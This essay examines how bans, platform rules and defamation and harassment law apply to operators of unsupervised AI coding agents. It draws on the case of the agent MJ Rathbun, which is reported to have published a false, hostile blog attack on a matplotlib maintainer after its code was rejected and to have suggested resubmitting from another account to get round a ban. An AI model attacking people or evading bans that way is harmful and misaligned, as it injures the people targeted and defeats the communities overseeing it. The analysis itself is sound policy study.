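How well a ban deters careless operators depends heavily on the cost of replacing a banned account. In the earlier example, supervision costs $250 a month, and an unsupervised agent has a 10% monthly chance of losing its account. Suppose a project requires five hours of work from newcomers before it trusts them, and the operator values an hour at $50. Replacing the account would cost $250, so the expected cost of a ban is only $25 a month. A ban would deter this operator only if the project caught the unsupervised agent practically every month, or if the account cost $2,500 to replace. Ten such projects could raise the replacement cost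 to $2,500 by honouring one another's bans.

This calculation assumes that the operator does the five hours of work. An agent could do it overnight for the price of running the model. Waiting periods have a similar weakness, because an agent doesn't get bored and its operator can leave it running. Entry requirements that have discouraged human troublemakers for decades may therefore take an agent's operator almost no effort or money. To deter operators, a platform has to require something an agent can't easily provide for them, such as an identity check or an introduction from a person.

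### Vouching

Vouch, the tool that the terminal program Ghostty uses for its denouncement list, is based on introductions. A project can set it to refuse anyone whom an established member has not vouched for. Yang and colleagues describe how projects can also recognise one another's vouches, forming a web of trust. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, requiring a vouch ends the advantage of a fresh account, because a banned operator who returns under a new name has no access until they persuade somebody to vouch for them again.

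Vouching also prevents first offences, which an ordinary ban can't do. However, much of the work falls on the volunteers who have to assess strangers, and many beginners know nobody in the project who could vouch for them. Members may also vouch for an agent by mistake, because it can hold a friendly, competent conversation for weeks and they have little reason to look closely if they lose nothing by being wrong. A project could encourage members to check more carefully by suspending their right to vouch after a bad introduction, but some would then stop introducing anyone they didn't already know.

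Friedman and Resnick proposed another way to make bans last, which is to give people free identifiers they cannot replace. A trusted body would issue each person one identifier per community, using encryption so that nobody could connect it to the person's name. If operators had such identifiers, a platform could ban an operator and every agent they run without learning who they are. GitHub's limit on free accounts has the same aim but relies on email addresses, which people can replace in minutes.

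### What happened to people and communities after bans

No study has followed the operators of banned AI agents. Researchers have studied bans on hateful communities and prominent provocateurs, but those people, unlike careless operators, knew what they were posting and wanted to post it. Some of the results may also show only incapacitation rather than deterrence.

The strongest sign of deterrence comes from Reddit. In 2015 the company closed two forums, r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown, but let their members keep their accounts. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and co-authors (2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments and compared these members with similar users of other forums. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

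Incapacitation can't fully explain this, because the members could still have used the same words elsewhere on Reddit. They may have feared losing their accounts or more of their forums, lost interest without an audience that encouraged them, or adapted to the norms of the forums they joined. The study can't separate these explanations. It also can't show that people who left Reddit behaved any better, and the researchers acknowledged that Reddit might have moved the problem to other sites.

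Bans on individuals provide less direct evidence of deterrence. Shagun Jhaver and co-authors (2021) used more than 49 million tweets to examine Twitter's removal of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and two other far-right figures. Posts mentioning the three fell by about 92% on average. This is mostly incapacitation, since the three could no longer post and their supporters had nothing new from them to share. The supporters also posted about 13% less, and their posts scored about 6% lower on an automated measure of toxicity. Twitter hadn't banned these supporters, so fear of a ban may have contributed, but so may the loss of the people they had come to follow.

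Stefan McCabe and co-authors (2024) studied a much larger purge, Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts associated with misinformation after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In a panel of more than 500,000 users, the circulation of misinformation fell among both the banned accounts and their followers. The followers had fewer such posts to pass on, so deterrence is not needed to explain that part of the fall. Many people who spread misinformation but were not banned also left Twitter. Some may have expected to be banned next, while others may have left in protest or followed their friends. The attack also changed what people were talking about, which makes the effect of the bans hard to isolate.

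Whether people continue elsewhere depends on how much they lose by moving. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and co-authors (2021) followed two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to websites that their members had set up. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving. This suggests that the move had an incapacitation effect beyond Reddit, because a separate website is harder to find and less convenient. But users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation at the new site, so the members who moved had not become more cautious.

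A later study by Horta Ribeiro and co-authors (2023) found that the shutdown of the social network Parler did not reduce its users' total activity on fringe networks, including Parler. The site went offline for several weeks in early 2021 after technology companies withdrew their services. The researchers used panel data on which sites people visited to compare active Parler users with similar people. Losing Parler raised the chance that its users visited another fringe network on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers and 15.9 points on phones. The shutdown did not even incapacitate users, because they could easily switch to close substitutes such as Gab and Rumble.

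An agent blocked by one project usually has close substitutes too. It can look for bugs in thousands of other projects, and its operator loses nothing by moving it because the agent has no social ties to the project. The agent may not even need to move, since its operator can open a new account. The curl project's bans failed for the same reason.

Manoj Niverthi, Gaurav Verma and Srijan Kumar (2022) studied this kind of ban evasion on Wikipedia. They collected 8,551 pairs of accounts, each made up of a banned account and the one its owner returned with. The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and the text they added. The ban neither deterred these people nor kept them out for long. The study can't show how common this is, because it includes only evaders whom Wikipedia caught.

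Platforms can use the resemblance between accounts to enforce bans. The researchers' software could distinguish evaders from other users fairly well by their early behaviour, though not reliably enough to ban anyone automatically. A careless operator who restarts an agent with the same instruction files will probably produce an account with the same interests and turns of phrase. But an operator who wants to hide can change the model and rewrite the personality file in minutes, which is much easier than changing one's own habits.

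The evidence is therefore much better for incapacitation than for deterrence. Incapacitation is strongest where people lose an audience they can't easily rebuild, and most operators of agents have no such audience. Careless operators may still respond better than the people in these studies, since they never meant to cause trouble and may first learn of it from a ban. But if the notice goes to an account that only the agent reads, the operator won't see it, and the agent may decide for itself what to do next. The agent MJ Rathbun suggested resubmitting its code from a different account.

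### Legitimate newcomers

If bans work only when newcomers must meet entry requirements, they will exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. Wolvereness, a moderator of the Reddit forum r/opensource, provoked this objection on 24 October 2026 by announcing that the forum would no longer accept any project that uses AI, is made by AI or is intended for AI. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) lists the other requirements. A project must be at least a year old, with an existing community and "subjectively 3+" contributors. The poster's Reddit account must also be at least a year old and have a significant record of contributions.

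These rules exclude software that doesn't involve AI. One developer had maintained a package alone for nine years, without AI, and had earned more than 300 stars on GitHub, but no longer qualified because the package had no other contributors. The moderators couldn't distinguish AI-written posts from AI-translated ones, so they also told people who don't speak English to find another community. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that young projects need users and contributors before they can post, and that posting is one of the ways to find them.

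When someone asked how moderators would tell a project built by AI from one that used it only to look for bugs, Wolvereness replied, "There's no 'objective' way to implement this policy." The moderators would use their discretion. They would also permanently ban anyone who asked for an exception after trying to post. Wolvereness connected this rule to an estimated 20 such messages a day. At five minutes each, answering them would take a volunteer an hour and forty minutes daily. That explains why the moderators wanted fewer appeals, but a permanent ban for asking is harsh, particularly when the policy is so vague.

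Pearl (2026) reports in *'Tokens Are Cheap'* that someone created r/TrueOpenSource, which tolerates AI, within a day, and that Wolvereness hoped it would be "a great refuge for those affected by this policy". The new forum is a reasonable alternative for people who want to discuss AI projects, because a forum may choose its own subject. It helps the nine-year maintainer less, because a day-old forum has few of the readers who made r/opensource worth posting to.

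Pearl judged that the forum's members were broadly receptive, with many exceptions. The moderators disagreed with one another. Dan Brown, another moderator, objected to the language rule and said he saw no sign that anyone had consulted the team. By 26 October he was leaving, citing stress and the escalating dispute. That day, Wolvereness promised adjustments and said that Linux would remain welcome, even though its creator, Linus Torvalds, had announced that month that he used AI to write code for it. Popular AI objected that this reassured a famous project's developers but left those of small projects without a test they could apply before posting.

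If Friedman and Resnick are right, no set of rules could have spared newcomers entirely, but r/opensource chose some unusually poor entry requirements. A professional spammer can buy a year-old Reddit account, which an honest beginner probably won't do. The number of contributors to a project is weak evidence of whether anyone supervises its AI tools. Nonprofits could apply in advance for a waiver of the project and account requirements. The moderators might have offered individual developers the same option, perhaps limiting how many applications they read each week.

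Other projects have adopted narrower rules. Maintainers of Mypy, which checks Python code for errors, close pull requests from new contributors only if a language model wrote most of the code with little human input. Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time. An agent sending dozens would quickly reach that limit, which would hardly affect a beginner making one careful contribution.

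## How defamation and harassment law reach an operator who did not write the words

Maintainers can ban an agent without proving anything about its operator, but someone who wants damages has to show a court that the operator did something wrong. That is straightforward if the operator wrote or ordered a false attack, but harder if the agent chose the target, wrote the post and published it unsupervised, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun claimed. Suppose this account is true, and Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer the agent attacked, had discovered the operator's name and sued.

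### Why he would have to sue the operator

In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, such as a lawyer negotiating for a client. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026) that an AI system is property under current law. It has no rights or duties, and nobody can sue it. Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood by statute.

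In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a bereavement discount after the trip. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

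If an agent is treated as a tool, the operator can't use it as an excuse, but the victim also loses an easy claim. Under vicarious liability, employers normally pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. This requires an employee who has committed a wrong. If a company's press officer had maliciously written the attack, Shambaugh could have sued the company for the press officer's malice. A tool can't be malicious or negligent, so he would have to show that the operator was at fault, for example in how they configured the agent, whether they checked its work, or what they did when it went wrong.

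Some scholars would apply the law on workers anyway. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the attack on Shambaugh as a test case. An employer isn't liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job, and people who hire independent contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' methods. Either analogy could shift blame from an agent's operator to the software's developer. In Yao's view, the operator's share of the blame depends on how much freedom they deliberately gave the agent and whether they disregarded signs of trouble. The developer might still be primarily liable if its system could publish damaging claims without prompting anyone to review them.

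That approach suits a commercial product better than OpenClaw, which is free and which users can reconfigure as they like. MJ Rathbun's operator chose to let the agent publish without approval. The contractor analogy also works less well for software, because the victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor instead.

### What California's AB 316 removes

The California Legislature put part of the tool rule into statute with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers someone running OpenClaw at home as well as the companies that make the models. One legislative analysis gives defamatory content as an example of where a defendant might otherwise try this argument.

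The change is modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant using the argument successfully, and plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025, and the final version lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

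If California law applied, MJ Rathbun's operator could not argue in defense that the agent had acted on its own. They could still argue that no reasonable person would have expected a coding agent to investigate and attack a maintainer. Both arguments rely on much the same facts, and it is unclear how courts will separate them.

### A false statement of fact

A plaintiff claiming defamation in the United States must show that a false and defamatory statement of fact reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). Whether a statement counts as fact depends on how it would reasonably appear to readers, regardless of how the defendant labels it, according to an Arizona decision quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part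 1* (2025).

Much of the attack on Shambaugh would fail this test. The agent introduced its theory about his motives with "Here's what I think actually happened", and "It's insecurity, plain and simple" is a guess about his state of mind. The agent accused him of hypocrisy because matplotlib had accepted his 25% speed improvement and refused the agent's 36% one, a comparison it repeated in a second post. American courts generally protect an opinion if the writer sets out the true facts behind it, since readers can then judge for themselves.

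The invented details that Shambaugh complained of are a more promising basis for a defamation claim. The post also said that he had hidden comments from other bots, a statement that a court could check. But a false detail must also harm his reputation, and an invented benchmark result probably wouldn't.

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT made mistakes and had seen repeated warnings about them.

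People who came across MJ Rathbun's blog had no such experience of the agent. They could see that the author was an AI, which may have made some of them trust it less. But HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) suggests that automated text can seem more objective than text by a person with visible interests. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the Georgia court's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more.

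### Publication and Section 230

A statement counts as published once someone other than its target has read it. The attack clearly meets this requirement, but Shambaugh would also have to show that the operator was the publisher. The operator had told the agent to create a website and to blog frequently, and had let it post without approval. A court that sees the agent as a tool would probably conclude that the operator published the posts. *Large Libel Models?*, a 2023 article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, notes that people have long brought defamation claims over errors in operating or designing machines, even when no human meant to make the statement.

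The operator might rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law. It bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". Section 230 would probably protect GitHub, which hosted the agent's blog, from a claim for damages because GitHub didn't write the post.

The law also protects individual users. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article in online discussion groups. An operator whose agent copied another person's libel word for word might therefore have a good defence.

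An original attack is different, because the operator would have to name someone else who provided the words. The law defines a content provider as a person or entity responsible for creating the information, even in part. An agent is not a legal person, so it's hard to see how it could qualify. But Reason treats it as an open question whether a chatbot could be its own speaker, and quotes Volokh's warning that immunity for AI output would "completely cut off any recourse" for the person libelled.

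The operator could instead name the company that made the model as the provider of the post. But the operator gave that general-purpose model its personality file and the instruction to blog. The definition includes people who are only partly responsible, so the operator would probably still count as a provider. AI companies may argue that their models only remix other people's words. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the falsehood did not exist anywhere until a chatbot produced it.

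Courts have also been narrowing Section 230's protection. In a case against TikTok, a federal appeals court held that the platform's algorithmic selection of users' videos was its own expression, so Section 230 did not apply. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes this ruling as going further than courts that protect publishing decisions but not design decisions. If a company can be the speaker when it selects other people's videos, it should more easily be the speaker when its AI agent writes a new post.

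### Fault when nobody read the post

In US defamation law, a private person has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which depends on what the defendant knew, not on spite. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the defendant must have known the statement was false or been aware that it was likely to be, and that the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence.

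The court rejected Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reasoning that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for any error however careful it had been. A careless operator would cite this ruling.

Shambaugh would argue that this operator took almost no care, not merely that agents sometimes make mistakes. The operator had told the agent to answer comments without asking and, by their own account, had not reviewed the post. Reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes, which is a small burden compared with the harm a false attack on a named person can do. A jury could reasonably find the operator negligent.

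The operator's best reply is that the attack was unforeseeable. Shambaugh himself knew of no earlier case like it. The personality file banned cruelty and leaks, although it also included the line "Everything else is fair game" and an instruction to call things out.

Later operators will find it harder to claim that they did not foresee the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, because of published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions, a deployer now "knows or ought to know" about such harm. Publicity about one attack can therefore strengthen lawsuits over later ones, even if it does not affect the first operator.

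A public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice, not just negligence. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that a failure to investigate does not prove actual malice unless the publisher seriously doubted the statement. An operator who hasn't read a post can't have doubts about it, so one who notices a dubious claim in a draft and approves it anyway is in more legal danger than one who never looks. American law thus gives operators a reason not to supervise what their agents publish about public figures.

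In a limited exception, the Supreme Court in 1989 allowed juries to infer actual malice when a newspaper had deliberately avoided learning the truth. An operator who disabled an agent's reports because they suspected it was libelling people might fall within it. The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" sounds more like a lack of interest than deliberate avoidance.

### Leaving the post online

The operator's legal risk increases once they know about the post. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that people can be liable for continuing to publish a defamatory statement if they have the required state of mind. It cites Volokh's work on people who leave their own posts online after learning that the posts are defamatory.

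This principle is older than the internet. In *Hellar v. Bianco*, a 1952 California case, someone had written a sexual slur about a woman on a tavern's washroom wall. Her husband asked the bartender to remove it, but the bartender didn't do so promptly. The appeals court said a jury should decide whether the tavern's owners had republished the slur by leaving it there.

In *Boston v. Athearn* (2014), a boy helped create a fake Facebook profile of a classmate. His parents punished him when they found out, but the profile stayed up for another eleven months. A Georgia court ruled that a jury could find the parents negligent for failing to supervise him after they learned of it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that companies have a similar duty to watch their agents while the agents are running and to respond to harm. An individual operator has at least as much control as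 a parent, since they can delete the agent's post themselves and switch the agent off.

MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the negative feedback but left the agent running and the attack online. According to Bloomberg Government's article, courts will probably view a failure to act after notice as evidence of reckless disregard, which would satisfy the actual malice standard.

But an operator can know that people dislike a post without knowing that it is false. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice standard, the Supreme Court did not consider the newspaper's refusal to retract an advertisement at the plaintiff's demand adequate evidence of actual malice. A victim has a better chance if they send the operator a message that identifies each false sentence and explains why it is false. Shambaugh didn't know whom to write to, and a comment that only the agent reads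 may not count as notice to its operator.

### Whether a maintainer is a public figure

In *Walters*, the court considered Mark Walters a public figure because he was a prominent commentator on constitutional rights with a large radio audience. The Supreme Court explained in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that the law treats public figures differently because they can usually reply through the media and have chosen to attract attention. Someone can also become a public figure for a single controversy by stepping into it to influence the outcome.

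The operator could point out that matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month and that Shambaugh helped enforce its policy on AI. Shambaugh began drafting a public reply on the day of the attack, spoke to several reporters, and has since called for legislation.

These arguments are weak. The downloads make the software well known, not its maintainers, and closing a pull request is routine work. Nearly all the publicity came after the attack, and the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't create their own defence by turning the plaintiff into a public figure. Shambaugh was probably a private person when the agent published its first post, though an attack on him today might be treated differently. He wrote that targeted defamation of this kind had mostly been reserved for public figures, and that "common people" now had to face it too.

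In a dispute about software, Rob Pike or Linus Torvalds would be more likely than a little-known maintainer to count as a public figure, and a public figure cannot win a defamation case by proving only that the operator was careless. The little-known maintainer would have an easier case to prove, but has less power to embarrass the operator because a complaint would reach fewer people than one from someone as famous as Pike.

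### Damage

*Walters* also failed for lack of damages. Only one person received the false accusation, and he realized it was false before acting on it. The attack on Shambaugh reached far more people. In the second instalment of his account on The Shamblog, he wrote that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally when someone linked directly to its blog rather than to his post or the GitHub discussion. He also worried that an employer's chatbot might find the agent's post years later and describe him as prejudiced.

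It is difficult to put a monetary value on this harm. Shambaugh later wrote that his quick response had worked, at least for the time being, and he didn't report losing a job. Someone in his position can claim damages for humiliation and damage to his reputation without a financial loss, but he needs evidence of those harms.

*Gertz* also limits the damages a merely negligent defendant has to pay. If the statement is about a matter of public concern, a court cannot presume harm or award punitive damages without proof of actual malice. The role of AI agents in open-source software is very likely a matter of public concern. Economists recommend larger awards when many wrongdoers are never sued, but American courts could not use punitive damages for that purpose against this operator.

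Fault is easier to establish under English law because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Under the Defamation Act 1996, someone who is not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement has a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that they were helping to publish something defamatory. An operator might argue that they are none of these because the agent wrote the post, but they would struggle to show reasonable care if they never checked the agent's work.

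The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Tedone thinks this would be hard to prove if few people saw the statement or readers didn't believe it. A widely read blog post that names its target is more likely to meet this requirement than a private chatbot conversation, though Shambaugh's successful reply might weaken his case.

Canadian law is more favourable to victims. According to *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026), a claimant need only show that the words were defamatory, referred to the claimant and reached someone else. An individual might be liable for giving an agent objectives that made it more likely to disparage people.

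### Whom people have sued over AI-written text

The main defamation cases about AI-written falsehoods have been against AI companies, so evidence of how courts treat the people and businesses that use AI has to come from other areas of law.

| Case | Defendant | Type of dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, US, 2023 | Lawyers who used ChatGPT (sanctioned during their client's suit) | Invented court decisions in a legal brief | Judge fined them |
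| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Canada, 2024 | Company using a chatbot | Wrong advice to a customer | Airline had to pay |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, US, May 2025 | AI company | Defamation | OpenAI won |
| German ruling, June 2026 | AI company (Google) | AI summaries in search results | Court held Google liable |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, US, July 2026 | AI company | Defamation | Case may proceed |

The German court rejected a defence much like the one that had helped OpenAI. Google argued that users could check its AI summaries and knew not to trust them blindly. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability*, the court nevertheless considered the summaries an expression of Google's own business activities. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is responsible for writers it hires. This would make operators of home agents responsible too,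 and could bring back a form of vicarious liability.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. She applied ordinary defamation precedents and postponed the novel questions about AI.

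Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model and that he learned this from the chatbot itself. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. Adams would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. If courts eventually accept a chatbot's statements about itself, a victim could quote what an agent says about its instructions as evidence against its operator. Such evidence can be unreliable, as when MJ Rathbun gave a muddled account of who had deployed it.

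*Mata* is closer to the position of an operator who doesn't check an agent's output. Two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and, Yao notes, kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the cases existed. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case suggests that judges have little patience with people who stand behind AI text they haven't checked. But lawyers sign what they file and have a professional duty to check it. A hobbyist with an agent has no comparable duty, and a court would have to decide how much checking to expect.

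### Harassment in American law

A defamation claim concerns the truth of particular statements, while harassment law covers repeated conduct, even if the statements are true. Harassment would be the more natural claim if an agent wrote about the same person every day.

The federal stalking statute covers electronic communications that cause substantial emotional distress, but only if the defendant intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them for one of those purposes. It also requires at least two acts that show a continuing purpose. A careless operator, by definition, did not intend the harm, so the statute would not apply to them even if their agent published fifty attacks.

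The US Constitution also limits states' power to punish threats. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some suggesting that she should die. Colorado convicted him of stalking under a rule that considered only how a reasonable person would understand the messages. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his words as threats of violence.

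An operator who never considered that their agent might threaten someone is negligent but not reckless. One who learns of a first threat and lets the agent continue could be reckless about the second. The passages Shambaugh quoted from the attack on him contained no threat of violence, so *Counterman* would matter more in a case where an agent made one.

Even a civil order to stop harassment can require more than carelessness. California courts can issue one when there is no threat of violence, but the conduct must be "knowing and willful". An operator who keeps the agent running after receiving a complaint fits that description better than one who doesn't know about the posts.

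### Harassment in English law

England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 has a lower threshold. It prohibits a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible knows or "ought to know" that it does. A court considers whether a reasonable person with the same information would have realised this. The victim can sue for anxiety and financial loss and ask for an injunction. Harassment is also a crime.

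In *Ferguson v. British Gas* (2009), the English Court of Appeal refused to throw out a harassment claim over computer-generated letters. Lisa Ferguson had stopped being a British Gas customer, but despite her complaints, the company kept billing her for money she didn't owe and threatening to cut off her gas and report her to credit agencies. British Gas argued, among other things, that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The court rejected this argument because people program computers and enter the information.

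The decision established only that Ferguson had an arguable case, and an AI agent's wording is far less fixed than billing software's. The decision is still a useful precedent against an operator who ignores complaints. The operator would not need to have intended distress, or even read every message.

Under the Act, a course of conduct against one person must include at least two occasions, and the behaviour must be serious enough to be oppressive, not merely annoying. MJ Rathbun published the attack, linked to it in a comment addressed to Shambaugh, and described it as a "counterattack" in another post, all within hours. It then apologised. A court might well see this as a single episode. The operator also knew little about it until the agent reported the reaction.

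Suppose instead that an agent posted about the same maintainer every week for two months, and the maintainer complained to the operator after the first post. A reasonable person who received that complaint would probably have checked the agent and recognised the later posts as harassment. The operator's carelessness could then be enough for liability in England, while the American stalking statute would still require intent. In either country, the maintainer would have to know who the operator was.

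### The European Union's new product rules

Europe's updated Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI systems and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation or financial loss alone, such as a cancelled contract. If an agent's attacks made someone clinically depressed, that person might have a claim against the manufacturer of the AI product. A person who was only humiliated or lost work would need to use national defamation law.

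The directive mainly applies to manufacturers and others who supply products, not the people who use them. A business that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others can count as a manufacturer, but a hobbyist who rewrites a personality file for their own agent would not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more relevant to operators. It would have made certain claims based on fault in providing or using AI easier for victims to prove, partly by letting courts presume a causal link. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025. Claims against a careless operator therefore still depend on each country's law. In Germany, for example, a victim can obtain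 an order to remove an unlawful attack without proving fault, but generally has to prove fault to recover damages.

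## Whether legal liability changes behaviour: harassment law and the first agent cases

Legal liability does not deter people who expect never to be sued, even if a suit against them would succeed. Few disputes over AI agents have reached a court, so the closest evidence on how often people face legal consequences comes from online harassment by humans.

### From online harassment to a conviction

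The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2024) estimated that about 1.5 million people in England and Wales were victims of stalking in the year to March 2024. About 635,000 of them, or 42%, said the stalking had involved online methods such as threatening messages. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Experiences of stalking*, police recorded 129,076 stalking offences that year, roughly one for every twelve victims.

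The comparison is rough, because the survey counts people while the police count offences, and the two define stalking slightly differently. But many victims probably never contact the police. Janickyj (2026) found that victims most often saw their experience as wrong but not a crime, and that people were less likely to see cyberstalking as a crime than physical stalking. Someone harassed by software might be even less inclined to report it.

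Most recorded offences don't lead to a charge. Even for crimes involving a knife, the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* gives a charge rate of 13.0%. The table below optimistically applies that rate to stalking. For convictions, it uses a figure of under 2% of reported cases from the Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a charity that runs the national stalking helpline.

| Stage | Per 1,000 stalking victims |
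|---|---|
| Police record an offence | 86 |
| Prosecutors charge someone, at the knife-crime rate | 11 |
| A court convicts someone | fewer than 2 |

The most serious stalking offence in England carries up to ten years in prison, but stalking very rarely leads to a conviction. The earlier example assumed a 2% monthly chance of harm and supervision costing $250. If sanctions followed harm as rarely as convictions follow stalking, a sanction would have to cost the operator more than $7 million to make supervision worthwhile.

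American figures are similarly discouraging. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people were stalked in 2019 and that 29% of them reported it to the police. Researchers at RAND counted fewer than 100 federal cyberstalking cases filed that year, although states bring most stalking prosecutions.

These are criminal cases, mostly about deliberate conduct. A careless operator is more likely to face a civil claim, and neither country publishes figures on how many harassment victims sue and collect damages. Probably few do, because they have to pay a lawyer and find the defendant without police powers.

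### Whether harassment laws reduce harassment

Crime figures can't show whether these laws work. Police in England and Wales recorded 2,885 stalking offences in the year to March 2015 and about 45 times as many in 2024, but ONS warns that counting rules and victims' willingness to come forward affect the figures. Janickyj found that cyberstalking had become more common over the past decade, and had increased faster than other kinds of stalking. But people also spent more of their lives online, and nobody knows how much cyberstalking there would have been without a law against it.

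No published study appears to isolate the effect of a cyberstalking law on offending. The evidence on anti-bullying laws is somewhat better. Mark Hatzenbuehler and co-authors (2015) compared the laws of 25 US states with a survey of more than 60,000 students. The odds that a student reported being cyberbullied were 20% lower in states whose laws had at least one feature recommended by the federal Department of Education. The study compared states at a single point in time, so those with stronger laws may have differed in other ways. Daniel Rees, Joseph Sabia and Gokhan Kumpas (2022) used changes in state laws over time, a more convincing method, and also found that bullying fell.

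However, these laws mainly require schools to adopt policies and deal with complaints. Teachers know the bully and see them every day, so some response is far more likely than if it depended on a lawsuit. The results therefore support giving a duty to whoever runs the place where the harm happens more than they support making individuals pay damages.

### Making the platform responsible

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, they had to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours and most other illegal posts within a week. Companies that systematically failed to do so could be fined up to €50 million. The law covered insults and defamation as well as threats and incitement, so it could have applied if an AI agent had attacked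 someone in a post on a large social network. European Union rules have since largely replaced it.

Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko (2021) studied how Germany's online hate speech law, NetzDG, affected Twitter by comparing users in Germany with users in Austria, where people speak the same language but the law did not apply. They chose followers of each country's main far-right party and used software to score how hateful their tweets were. On migration and other sensitive topics, the scores of German tweets fell by about two percentage points relative to Austrian ones. Tweets about other subjects didn't change, so the German users had not become more polite in general.

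Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz looked for effects outside social media by comparing places in Germany with more and less far-right social media use, before and after the law. Hate crimes against refugees fell by about 1% for each additional standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) of far-right use. Online posts about refugees also became less inflammatory.

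Both effects are modest, and neither study shows that individual users became afraid of the law. The tweets could have become less hateful because Twitter removed the worst ones, because users expected removal and held back, or because people had fewer hateful posts to respond to. The fall in hate crimes is more informative because deleting posts doesn't directly reduce the number of recorded crimes. But it probably resulted from changes in what people read and whom they could reach online, rather than from a new risk of being sued.

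The law was also unusually easy to enforce because it targeted large social networks. Such a company has a known address, plenty of money and a regulator watching it, and it handles so many complaints that it expects to be caught if it ignores them. Someone running an AI agent at home has none of these characteristics and less reason to expect to be caught. The German results support requiring platforms to act on complaints about agents, which could get an attack taken down without anyone tracing the operator. They give little reason to expect that operators would supervise their agents more closely, unless platforms also had to penalise the accounts involved.

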